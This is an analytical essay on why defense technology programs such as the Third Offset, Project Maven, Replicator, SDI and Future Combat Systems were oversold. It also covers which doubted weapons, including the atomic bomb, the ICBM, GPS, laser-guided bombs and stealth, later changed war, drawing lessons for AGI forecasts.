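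Work was mostly right about the technology. Software has since become very good at recognizing images and summarizing text, and driverless cars, which he expected soon, have arrived. He was describing methods that had already begun to produce results, with companies paying for most of the progress, whereas the planners of 1983 had set dates for breakthroughs that nobody knew how to make.

### The money and the offices

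In December 2015 Work said that the Pentagon would spend $12 billion to $15 billion in fiscal year 2017 on war games, experiments and demonstrations for the Third Offset, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation*. Inside Defense reported that the request was $3.6 billion for that year and $18 billion over five years, with more than $6 billion of the five-year total going to classified work. The two sets of figures may not count the same things. But $3.6 billion was only about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's request that year, and SDI had averaged nearly as much a year when the dollar was worth almost twice as much.

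Work ran the effort through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a group of 15 to 20 senior officers and civilians that met every three months. A working group called the Breakfast Club met on Wednesday mornings to prepare the panel's business.

Two other offices did the buying and adapting. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ashton Carter set up in 2012 as deputy secretary, looked for new uses for existing weapons. It adapted the SM-6, a missile that Navy ships fire at aircraft, to hit ships as well. Its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

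The Defense Innovation Unit, which Carter opened in Silicon Valley after he became secretary, bought from technology companies that normally avoided the Pentagon. In one project, Navy SEALs wanted better armor for the first person through a door. The unit steered them instead to engineers from MIT, who built a small drone that flies in first and maps the room. That contract cost $1.5 million. Raj Shah, who ran the unit, told the RAND researchers that its real value was showing the Pentagon a faster way to buy. He also thought the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal without considering it.

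### Why the name disappeared

Nobody ever settled what the name covered. In a January 2015 speech published by Small Wars Journal, Work suggested that "offset strategies" might be more accurate, and War on the Rocks reported his view that Asia, Europe and the Middle East would need different ones. Five months after telling the Brussels audience that AI and autonomy were the "technological sauce", he said it drove him crazy when people said the Third Offset *was* AI and autonomy. He meant that new kinds of units and new ways of fighting mattered as much as the technology, as Krepinevich had concluded in 1992. But it is hard to defend a budget for a label that can cover almost any improvement.

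The armed services were wary too. Gentile and colleagues found that many officials at the early panel meetings thought they had heard the same ideas before, as "Transformation" and "Revolution in Military Affairs", and some planned to wait it out. Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them in March 2015 that this would be a mistake. The services also feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who took part, said the Navy agreed with Work's premises but had to keep running its existing fleet, and could not have changed much more without giving up some of its missions.

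The effort also depended heavily on Work, who left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired the panel once. The panel last met in the summer of 2018, and the Breakfast Club also closed. James Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, stopped using the name, saying the Third Offset was a way of getting new capabilities and not a strategy, but he did not reject the ideas.

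Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset ended largely because it had succeeded. The 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern, ahead of terrorism, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. In 2014, many officials still resisted calling China a competitor.

That conclusion should be discounted somewhat because it rests mostly on interviews with the people who ran the effort, several of whom cited the 2018 document as proof of their own influence. China's military growth and a new president more inclined to confront Beijing might have produced much the same text anyway. The RAND researchers acknowledge that they cannot show a direct link. They also say it would be difficult to call the Third Offset a success if it is taken literally, as a plan to cancel out Chinese and Russian strengths with new technology.

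### Hasik's doubt

Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, made the most useful criticism from the time, because he accepted that AI was advancing quickly. But he doubted that it would remain an American advantage. Government laboratories had developed stealth in secret, whereas companies that sell worldwide were doing much of the best work on AI and autonomy. China could buy the same products. He thought that Alphabet, Uber or Ford might well build a reliable self-driving truck long before any defense contractor did.

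Work had already conceded much of this. In Brussels he said that the world was full of "fast followers" and that he could accept this as long as the United States and its allies were the "fast leaders". A lead that has to be renewed every few years is less valuable than the lead stealth provided, but it may still be useful.

Hasik also worried that AI might help the other side more. Intelligent precision weapons work best against large, concentrated targets. The United States fights far from home and depends on aircraft carriers, crowded ports, big airbases and what he called iron mountains of supplies. China, fighting near its own coast, can hide its missiles across half a continent. Hasik compared the danger to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier ships that it made them all obsolescent, including Britain's own large fleet, which gave Germany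 some hope of catching up.

Hasik quotes a blunter critic, James Carafano, who within days of Hagel's speech had called the Third Offset a "fairy dust" strategy and said that relying on technology not yet in hand was wishful thinking. Hasik replied that the Pentagon had made the same kind of bet in the 1970s and won. He had more sympathy for Benjamin Jensen of the Marine Corps University, who complained that officials were choosing impressive technologies without a unifying idea of how to fight with them. Carafano's objection was to a claim about capability, and it looks weak now that much of the technology has arrived. Hasik was questioning a claim about the technology's effect, and that question is still open.

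### Project Maven

Work put three demonstration projects under his panel. One used AI to help analysts look for signs of North Korean missiles in satellite images. Another, a center for military and intelligence staff who work on space, became permanent under a new name. The third was Project Maven, which Work set up on April 26, 2017, less than three months before he left.

American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven was meant to use machine learning to find what mattered in the footage. Google worked on the project, but in 2018 thousands of its employees objected to helping with "the business of war", and the company decided not to continue. This was a setback for the Third Offset's plan to rely on commercial firms, though other companies took on the work.

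Officials briefed Shanahan on Maven at the one panel meeting he chaired. Kathryn Harris, a former aide to Hagel who worked on the initiative, traces a direct line from that meeting to the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon created in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office. Officials were dividing up Maven at about the same time, and Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress was holding up the transfer. Five years after Work's memo, Maven seemed in some danger of getting lost in the bureaucracy.

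There were also reasons to doubt the technology. In December 2021 Patrick Tucker of Defense One reported on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, had described. An experimental program had learned to recognize a missile in data from one sensor, which viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. Its confidence scores would not have warned an officer that most of its identifications were wrong.

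Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His diagnosis is fair, and it points to a remedy that engineers in the 1980s lacked, since a learning system can improve with more varied examples. But an enemy will try to present the system with things it has never seen. Simpson also described only one experiment, now five years old, and did not say that the program was part of Maven, so his account is better evidence of how these systems can fail than of how often today's systems do.

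Since then the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, has spread quickly. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Wider licensing took effect on October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard also wants the system (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). American forces used AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

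These figures come from officials with a stake in the system, and they measure how many people have it more than how much it helps them. Some of the growth also has little to do with Work's battle network. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses. Ship readiness was also where the Navy got the most from AI in 1987. Still, Maven began with a few kinds of drone video and is now a routine tool for a large part of the American military, and neither the pilot's associate nor Brilliant Pebbles came close to that.

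### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old job, announced Replicator, a program run by the Defense Innovation Unit. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command lists contracts with more than 30 companies, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors. According to Inkstick, the program's aircraft included the Switchblade 600, which crashes into its target and explodes, and the Ghost-X, a small reconnaissance drone.

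Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the program had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, but the target of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so even 999 would have been less than half. Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service for the same shortfall, and the Wall Street Journal for faults in the drones and trouble getting them to work together.

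Defenders judged the program differently. Its former director, T. S. Allen, told Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and was on track to meet the goal when he left a few months earlier. MeriTalk reported thousands more on contract. Proponents also told The Washington Times (2025) that the larger aim was to change how the Pentagon buys. That may be true, and Shah had said much the same of the drone for the SEALs. But Hicks had promised to have drones in the field by a set date, and drones still on contract do not fulfill that promise.

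The Pentagon then moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group is focusing on larger attack drones, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’*. Like the Third Offset, Replicator lost its name within about two years of a change of administration, but the work continued.

### A fad, or a slow program under new names?

Someone who thinks the Third Offset was a passing fashion can point to its small budget, its vague definition and the end of the panel a year after Work left. On this view, the Pentagon now uses AI because companies developed it and drones because the war in Ukraine proved their value, and it would have bought both without any strategy. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, did cite Ukraine when he explained why the Army wanted Replicator's drones.

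The other view is that the Third Offset continued under other names and produced results late. Maven has kept its name since Work's 2017 memo, and it took nine years to reach 100,000 users. The Third Offset created the office that ran Replicator. On the weekend of Hagel's speech, Breaking Defense was already describing "swarms" of small, expendable autonomous weapons as the ultimate goal.

This second view is more convincing for Maven than for Replicator. The Defense Innovation Unit supplied Replicator's buying method, but most of the urgency seems to have come from the war in Ukraine. Either way, the Third Offset is a better example of officials expecting too much military AI too soon than of military AI never arriving.

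Contract and staffing records could settle more of this by showing how much of today's Maven grew out of the work of 2017 and 2018. If most of it is a product that Palantir would have sold to the Pentagon anyway, Work's project contributed less than the shared name suggests. If militaries without anything like the Third Offset adopted similar tools at about the same time, commercial progress probably explains the change better than Pentagon strategy does.

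Work set a stricter standard, saying that the technology would matter only with new units and new ways of fighting. A headquarters that runs the same procedures on better software has not met it. The Pentagon could test how much the software helps, as the Air Force did with Link 16. Matched staffs would fight the same exercises with and without Maven against an opponent free to hide and deceive, and the Pentagon would publish the error rates. It is harder to find out whether any of this offsets China's advantages, because China is building such systems too, and the two sides' systems do not fight each other in peacetime.

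## Why were these defense programs oversold?

Past defense programs are a reason to doubt AGI claims only to the extent that whatever led people to oversell those programs also affects claims about AI. Similarly, if a bridge falls because its steel was bad, engineers should inspect other bridges with steel from the same mill, but if it falls because a ship hit it, they have no new reason to suspect the others.

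Lin, a physicist who once worked on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, finds causes of overselling in psychology, military culture and the way the Pentagon hands out money. He has strong evidence that officials oversell, because he can quote them doing it, but his evidence about why is less direct. For the psychology, he mostly takes biases found in experiments on ordinary people and describes how they might mislead an imagined program manager, so the real cases have to come from the programs themselves.

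### Forecasts that leave out the past

Future Combat Systems, the Army's networked family of light vehicles, is a clear example of the planning fallacy, the habit of ignoring how similar efforts went. The Army began development in May 2003 and planned to decide on production in November 2008. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that this was faster than anyone had developed a single major weapon system, and the Army was developing 14 at once, plus the network. The program needed 53 critical technologies and about 34 million lines of software, five times as much as the Joint Strike Fighter, until then the Pentagon's largest software project.

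GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003) reports that by August 2003 the Army had already added about two years to the development phase. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) puts the program's expected cost at $92 billion in April 2004 and $108 billion in March 2005, though the higher figure seems to cover four systems that the lower one left out.

Lin describes another problem that would mislead even careful people. Officials rarely start a program without an encouraging early result. Suppose engineers propose 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound. A small early test passes 80 percent of the sound ideas and, by luck or because the test is easy, 20 percent of the unsound ones. Then 8 sound ideas and 18 unsound ones become programs. All 26 managers can show Congress a successful test, but more than two-thirds of their programs will fail. Lin adds that people who dislike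 uncertainty tend to settle on their first impression and resist later bad news.

### Wanting it to be true

In motivated reasoning, people set a lower standard of proof for what they hope is true. Lin, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, writes that people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. Answering either question requires evidence, so people feel rational asking it.

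In June 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the goal of missile defense was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions to any problems" along the way. He treated the goal's value as a reason to think engineers could reach it. Lin suspects that similar wishes lead officials to expect that an enemy won't find a way to counter a new weapon, a mistake known as the "fallacy of the last move".

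Lin uses Weinberger's remark to illustrate the American military's "can-do" culture, which teaches soldiers to put the mission first and never quit. That attitude helps in combat, but it is less useful for judging whether a laser can be made a hundred times more powerful, because determination doesn't affect whether it can. General James Abrahamson showed the same attitude in 1984, when he was running SDI and said that Americans could do almost anything technical if they decided to. Two years later he told a Harvard audience that the United States could deploy a space-based defense in the "mid to late" 1990s (Gerber, *\`Star Wars' Termed Possible in 1990s*). In the mid-1990s the Pentagon was instead working mainly on defenses against shorter-range missiles.

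Leaders of the Future Combat Systems program thought managers "needed to maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated and should not dwell on problems, according to a later RAND study quoted by Lin. Lower-level government officials felt discouraged from reporting problems to their superiors, and some mid-level officers feared that doing so would hurt their careers. Leaders of such a program can sincerely believe claims that are badly wrong because the people who know about the problems have stopped reporting them.

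### Saying what wins the money

Some overselling is strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval or funding. Lin explains that managers are tempted to do this because a program that loses its funding early never gets the chance to prove itself, and because being candid about problems may help other programs competing for the same money.

GAO's 2004 testimony includes a rare admission by Army officials that the date for fielding Future Combat Systems was ambitious and that the program had not really been ready for full development when the Pentagon approved it. They thought it had to go ahead anyway, to create "irreversible momentum" and change the Army's culture.

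On the Pentagon's scale of technological maturity, level 7 means that engineers have shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Pentagon policy was to start development at level 7 if possible, and at level 6 at the least. The Army began development with about three-quarters of its critical technologies below level 7, many at level 5 and several at levels 3 and 4. It expected to bring the last of them to level 7 in mid-2009, after the production decision, and planned to test the whole system together only once deliveries had begun. GAO did not accuse anyone of lying, and the officials were frank with its auditors. But the officials had committed the Army to a schedule partly because it would make the program hard to stop.

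An outsider usually can't tell whether a manager is misrepresenting a program or has talked himself into believing in it. Edward Teller may have believed everything he wrote about the X-ray laser. Lin thinks the effect on the institution may be identical either way, which is true for a congressman deciding how to vote, but the remedies differ. A sincere optimist might improve if someone showed him how long similar projects took, while a manager who already knows needs a different incentive.

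Rivalry between the armed services strengthens the incentive to oversell. Lin quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who observed in 1961 that the services compete more bitterly as the military budget shrinks. In peacetime, a budget cut is a more immediate threat than defeat in battle. After the Second World War, the Air Force and the Navy both wanted the job of dropping atomic bombs on the Soviet Union. In April 1949 the defense secretary canceled the Navy's new giant aircraft carrier, while the Air Force went on buying its B-36 bomber. That autumn, admirals told Congress that the B-36 was a poor weapon.

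The 1949 quarrel also shows a benefit of rivalry that Lin mostly leaves out. Each service had experts who understood the other's weapon and had strong reason to expose its faults. Missile defense and Future Combat Systems had fewer such opponents inside the Pentagon, at least in public.

### One customer, few judges and no rehearsal

These programs were oversold partly because there is little to correct exaggerated claims about weapons. Psychology can't be the whole explanation, because people who sell phones and cars are also hopeful and want money.

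An American weapons maker usually has one main customer, the federal government, which pays for development years before there is anything to use. Flaws can therefore take much longer to discover than they would in a phone, whose maker hears from customers within months. The officials who manage the money often also report to Congress on how the work is going. For Future Combat Systems, the Army hired a lead contractor to deal with the other companies on its behalf. By 2005 the contractor's team had more than 5,000 people and the Army's program office had hundreds, so the Army often lacked the experts to challenge what the contractor proposed.

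Some independent bodies did judge these programs well. The American Physical Society was right about beam weapons in 1987, and GAO warned about Future Combat Systems five years before the Pentagon canceled its vehicles. GAO also suggested alternatives, such as proving the network before building the vehicles. But neither body could stop a program. Congress had that power and cut SDI every year, but it depended on the Pentagon for much of its information.

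Secrecy further reduced the number of people who could judge these programs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* recounts that few senior officials knew of Reagan's missile defense plan until just before he announced it on television, although he had discussed the general idea with Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In an oral history published by ADST, a diplomat asked whether there was any consultation within the government answers, "There certainly wasn't." Most of the people who might have objected had not heard of the plan before Reagan made it public. Classification later kept the dispute over the X-ray laser out of public view until 1987.

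The last problem is that peacetime tests cannot fully reproduce a war. In 1966 the Army secretary, Stanley Resor, told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile shield and foresaw only minor fixes. He could say so because the system could not be tested against a real Soviet attack. Even combat is a limited test. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* points out that weapons may do very well in one war without ever facing the conditions of the quite different war they were designed for.

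Having a single buyer and deep secrecy does not make a technology fail. Stealth aircraft had both, and they worked. Engineers could measure an aircraft's radar signature on a test range, a kind of check that SDI's software writers never had.

### Gambling when money is short

Political scientist Kendrick Kuo explains why some militaries oversell new methods to themselves. In his dissertation, *Military Magic*, and in a 2022 article that Lin relies on, he argues that innovation is most likely to do harm when a service's commitments are growing and its resources are shrinking. Its officers then doubt that they can do their job and fear becoming irrelevant. Cutting commitments and raising taxes are both politically painful, so a new way of fighting that promises to do more with less is very attractive.

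In that mood, Kuo argues, officers listen to radical proposals they would normally distrust and read thin evidence generously. They also dismiss critics too quickly, since they can blame any bad result in an exercise on the exercise being artificial. They make room for the new method by cutting back the old ones. When war comes, the new method can't do everything alone, and the old skills that would have made up for its gaps are gone.

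Kuo's main example is the tank. He thinks Britain was the bolder innovator between the world wars, which is nearly the reverse of the usual story that Germany invented the blitzkrieg while conservative British generals held their reformers back. The British Army, with an empire to defend and too little money, formed armored brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with hardly any help from infantry or artillery. The Germans mostly added engines and radios to the combined tactics of 1918, and much of their army still walked or used horses. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British brigades did badly and had to relearn how to fight alongside infantry and artillery.

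Two armies differ in many ways besides their budgets, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, and Kuo treats only the British side as a direct test of his theory. Stephen Rosen had also reported evidence against the theory in *Winning the Next War* (1991), where a long search found no clear case of a harmful innovation in the American military, only failures to innovate. Kuo answers with American cases, including the "pentomic" division, which the Army adopted in the 1950s for the nuclear battlefield and abandoned within a few years. He was turning the argument into a book in 2025 and told George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) that it matters now because militaries everywhere are working out how to use emerging technologies.

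Lin thinks the United States has often been in the position Kuo describes, but the four programs fit that description unevenly. SDI began while Reagan was raising military spending quickly, so a shortage of money can't explain why it was oversold. The Third Offset came when China was growing stronger and Congress had capped the defense budget, as in Kuo's description, but the Pentagon spent little on it and the services refused to give up much for it. Future Combat Systems fits best, because the Army planned to give up heavy armor for information. GAO wrote that the concept had "the intrinsic attraction of doing more with less".

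### How much optimism is too much

Lin wants officials to stay hopeful, because nobody builds a thing that everyone says will never work. He cites research finding that overconfident executives make better use of chances to innovate but also waste money on bad investments. He concludes that confidence becomes excessive when it no longer responds to results. He recommends deciding in advance when a program must show progress or stop, bringing in outside reviewers early, and releasing money in stages. The Army did nearly the opposite with Future Combat Systems, planning to start production whether or not every part was ready.

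Lin also endorses futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Early forecasts focus on the obvious use and overlook what the technology still needs, such as power supplies or trained crews. Over decades, people meet those needs and find uses that nobody foresaw. Lin takes an example from Kathleen Hicks, the official behind Replicator: electricity's most important military use turned out to be not electrocuting enemy soldiers but radio, radar and everything that followed from them.

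Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer reach a similar view in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, which looks at the wars since 1914. They judge that most new military technologies disrupt the existing order for a while and that very few transform war. But they count the aircraft, tanks, submarines and radios of the First World War, taken together, as a transformation that few commanders recognized at the time. Their essay surveys famous cases without a systematic count, so "most" is a judgment.

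Amara's law is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't specify how long the short run is. It also best fits technologies that eventually succeeded. Speech recognition and driverless cars followed it, arriving late and then spreading widely, but the rail gun has not recovered so far. Lin partly concedes this when he says that people hear little about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble. So neither skeptics nor enthusiasts can infer from early hype or disappointment whether a technology will eventually succeed.

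Overselling should be worst where several of these conditions hold together:

- The forecasters gain money, rank or influence if others believe them.
- They work from their own plan and ignore how long similar projects took.
- One customer pays, and pays before the product exists.
- The people able to judge the work depend on the program, or secrecy keeps them from seeing it.
- Nobody can try the product in the conditions that matter until it is too late to fix.
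- Staff who report bad news put their careers at risk.
- The buyer has more to do than it can afford, and the technology promises to close the gap.

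## Which military technologies were doubted and then changed war?

Experts have also dismissed military technologies that later mattered a great deal, and a fair comparison with AGI has to include these cases as well as the oversold weapons. Several of the doubters had better reasons than people now remember, though, and some of the successes did less than their admirers say.

### The atomic bomb

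Soon after Harry Truman became president in April 1945, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the war, explained the atomic bomb to him at the White House while Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, listened. Truman recalled in his memoirs that Leahy called it "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off.

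Leahy had once run the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, and he later blamed his mistake on his long experience with explosives. Those were chemical explosives, the best of which in 1945 were perhaps one and a half times as powerful as TNT. Splitting uranium atoms is a different process, and a kilogram of uranium that fissions completely releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. Physicists could estimate this from laboratory measurements in 1939, six years before anyone had a bomb. They did not yet know how much uranium a bomb would need, or whether factories could purify it in time.

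Bush's forecasts about the atomic bomb held up well. In July 1941 he told President Roosevelt that a bomb, if anyone could build one, would be a thousand times more powerful than existing explosives and that its use "might be determining", as Barton Bernstein recounts in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*. In September 1944 he told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that the United States could demonstrate a bomb equal to about 10,000 tons of high explosive before August 1, 1945, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. On April 25, 1945, Stimson was still promising a bomb "within four months", Hamby writes in *Truman and the Bomb*. The July 16 test had a force of about 20,000 tons. Bush had also expected the American and British monopoly to last no more than three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

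The atomic bomb went from a scientific forecast of sudden, decisive power to a working weapon faster than any other weapon discussed here, which is why AGI advocates such as Aschenbrenner choose it as their comparison. The example helps them rebut the complaint that promised breakthroughs always arrive late. It also gives a reason to hurry, since the first country to get the bomb had no nuclear rival for four years. Advocates can also point to Leahy, a distinguished expert who was confidently wrong about the bomb less than four months before Hiroshima. Officials make the comparison too. Lin quotes General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, who in 2024 called the changes he was seeing "as significant as the nuclear arms race".

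The atomic bomb is a weaker precedent for AGI than it looks. Physicists in 1939 could calculate the energy fission would release, but nobody has a comparable calculation of what it takes to build AGI. The bomb also depended on things the United States already had, including B-29 bombers, which cost more to develop than the bomb did, and captured islands within their range of Japan.

The atomic bomb's effect on war is harder to judge than its explosive force. Lin notes that scholars still debate how much the bomb had to do with Japan's surrender, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima. The American monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. The strategist Bernard Brodie is supposed to have said, after hearing of the bomb, that everything he had written about strategy was now redundant. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told this story in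 a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, and he thinks Brodie was wrong because people still learn a lot from reading him. Nuclear weapons clearly changed what the great powers dared to do to each other, but they had much less effect on the wars those powers went on fighting elsewhere.

### Bush and the long-range missile

On December 3, 1945, Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes his reasons. Germany's V-2 rocket had carried a ton of explosives 200 miles, which Bush thought was close to the limit for a single-stage rocket. He believed that longer-range missiles would be ruinously expensive and would miss, and that atomic bombs were too scarce to risk on them. Other scientists disagreed,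 including the physicists Leo Szilard and Philip Morrison, who spoke in favor of atomic missiles at the same hearings.

Bush's doubts about long-range missiles were reasonable in 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early atomic bombs weighed five tons and had an effective radius of about half a mile. A missile that could reach the Soviet Union would have had to carry five times the V-2's load about 25 times as far and land within half a mile of the target.

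The hydrogen bomb removed much of the accuracy problem. It typically releases hundreds of times as much energy as the early atomic bombs, and the distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the energy. So a bomb 125 times as powerful destroys buildings five times as far away, and a missile carrying it can miss by two and a half miles instead of half a mile and still destroy its target. Engineers also found ways to make these warheads small. In March 1954 the Air Force gave the long-range missile a high priority. The first flight of the Atlas missile failed in 1957, and at one point in 1959 five launches in a row failed, according to Time's *Defense* (1964). An Air Force crew received the first operational Atlas late that year. By the late 1960s such missiles were the main way both superpowers planned to deliver nuclear weapons.

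The long-range missile took fourteen years, so Bush was not far off when he said "many years". His mistake was to go from doubting the date to doubting the idea itself. In 1948 he advised the defense secretary that long-range missiles would be a waste. The advice may have done little harm, since Gainor thinks the weakness of the early bombs and technical difficulties explain the delay. Bush was very well informed, and he was right about the bomb. But in the same few years he had high hopes for the ramjet, a jet engine without a compressor, and it disappointed him.

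A doubted weapon can also succeed without giving its inventor a lasting advantage. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several separately aimed warheads on a single missile (MIRV). In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called it the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. Lin recounts that the Soviet Union soon had its own version, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to fire first in a crisis. MIRV worked as its engineers had claimed, but it did not do for the United States what officials had said it would.

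### GPS and the auditors

A 1977 GAO report on the satellite navigation system GPS, then called NAVSTAR, criticized how the program had begun, but its main findings did not suggest that the satellites would not work. The report is therefore milder than its reputation as a favorite example of government auditors failing to appreciate a technology. Lin writes that it criticized GPS because future users had never formally established that they needed it. *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan* (Staats, 1977) checked whether the program had begun in the way a commission on government buying recommended, and found that it mostly had not. The Pentagon had not stated the need separately from the solution or explored rival systems. Staats, who headed GAO, also noted that the program was older than the commission's advice and had followed the rules of its time.

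GAO's more serious doubts came in other reports. *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1977) pointed to technical problems, some with untested solutions, and to performance requirements that nobody had set. In January 1979, *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System*, subtitled "A Program with Many Uncertainties," criticized the Pentagon's estimate of $1.7 billion for leaving out more than $2.5 billion in related costs. After test results came in, GAO accepted in February 1980 that the system was significantly more accurate than any existing one, in a report whose title begins *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions*.

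The tests could settle the matter because the claim was easy to check. Anyone can stand on a surveyed spot and compare the receiver's reading with the known position. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from a very accurate clock, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect, and a fourth satellite corrects for the clock's error. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so the planned accuracy of 10 meters requires timing to about 33 billionths of a second.

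GPS was late. In 1977 the Pentagon expected a first working version in 1983, and the Air Force did not declare the full system ready until 1995. When the Gulf War began in 1991, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. Even so, Wirtz credits GPS with letting American armored divisions cross a desert without landmarks and surprise Iraq's Republican Guard. Receivers later became small enough to fit in phones and bombs, and now nearly every American vehicle, ship and aircraft depends on GPS. The military worries, with some reason, that it depends on GPS too much. Russian jamming in Ukraine has badly reduced the accuracy of GPS-guided shells.

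### Guided bombs and the Thanh Hoa bridge

In April 1965 American aircraft attacked the bridge at Thanh Hoa, which carried road and rail traffic toward South Vietnam. They hit it with 750-pound bombs and Bullpup missiles, which pilots steered by radio. The Bullpups did little more than scorch it. By the time the bombing of the North stopped in 1968, Americans had flown more than 800 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft, and it still stood. Someone judging guided weapons by the Bullpup would have thought they were oversold.

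On May 13, 1972, fourteen F-4 fighters returned to the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam with laser-guided bombs and knocked a span off its support without losing an aircraft. One plane shines a laser on the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose finds the reflection, and small fins steer the bomb toward it. Comparing this raid with earlier ones slightly overstates the benefit of laser guidance, because the 1972 bombs were also much heavier, at 2,000 and 3,000 pounds. Clouds had blocked the laser on an attempt that April.

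The gain is still enormous. Air forces measure accuracy by the radius, r, of the circle within which half the bombs land. If a target's area, A, is small compared with the circle, one bomb's chance of hitting it is about 0.69 × A ÷ (π × r²). Halving r therefore cuts the number of bombs needed to a quarter. The table applies this formula to a building 60 by 100 feet, using the accuracy figures that Air Force historians usually give. In the last row, the circle is smaller than the building, so the approximation fails and the figure comes from the full calculation.

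| Bombing | Half the bombs land within | Bombs for each expected hit |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, heavy bombers | 3,300 feet | About 8,200 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet | About 760 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 400 feet | About 120 |
| Vietnam, laser-guided | 25 feet | Between 1 and 2 |

These are hits on a known building in clear weather, and conditions in war are often worse. GAO's 1997 review of the Gulf War air campaign, which Abou-Elias and Hartung cite, found that aircraft dropped an average of about four laser-guided bombs on each target the auditors examined, partly because pilots often could not tell whether the first had worked. Cloud, smoke and dust also interfered with the sensors. Four bombs per target is more than the promised one but still a small fraction of 120.

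Guided bombs changed how air forces fight, and the thesis of a Revolution in Military Affairs rests largely on them. But they did not win the Vietnam War for the United States. After American guided bombs damaged the Thanh Hoa bridge in 1972, the North Vietnamese repaired it and used other crossings. The Americans had to bomb it again that year, and Hanoi won in 1975.

### Stealth and the reformers

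In the early 1980s a group of critics in the Pentagon and Congress, known as the military reformers, argued that American weapons had become too complicated. The best known included Pierre Sprey, who had helped shape the A-10 attack plane and the F-16, and Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst. The reformers argued that complex weapons cost more, so the services buy fewer of them, and that they break down more, so keeping them running uses up money that should pay for fuel, spare parts and training. They expected this to produce a small force of impressive machines with badly prepared crews.

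Stealth aircraft seemed to be everything the reformers disliked. The F-117 had flat surfaces that scattered radar waves away from the sender, and it needed special coatings and a lot of maintenance. It was secret until 1988, so the reformers made most of their case without knowing it existed. In 1991 F-117s flew about 1,300 sorties against Iraq without a loss, many of them over Baghdad, the most heavily defended city in the country.

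GAO's 1997 review also corrected the Pentagon's claim that F-117s hit their targets 80 percent of the time. The auditors found that 55 to 80 percent of the bombs released hit their targets, and that the planes released bombs on only about three-quarters of their planned strikes. Multiplying the two gives a 41 to 60 percent chance that a planned strike would hit. The F-117s also flew only at night, when some non-stealth aircraft avoided losses too, so darkness was partly responsible for their survival. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot one down with an old Soviet-designed missile.

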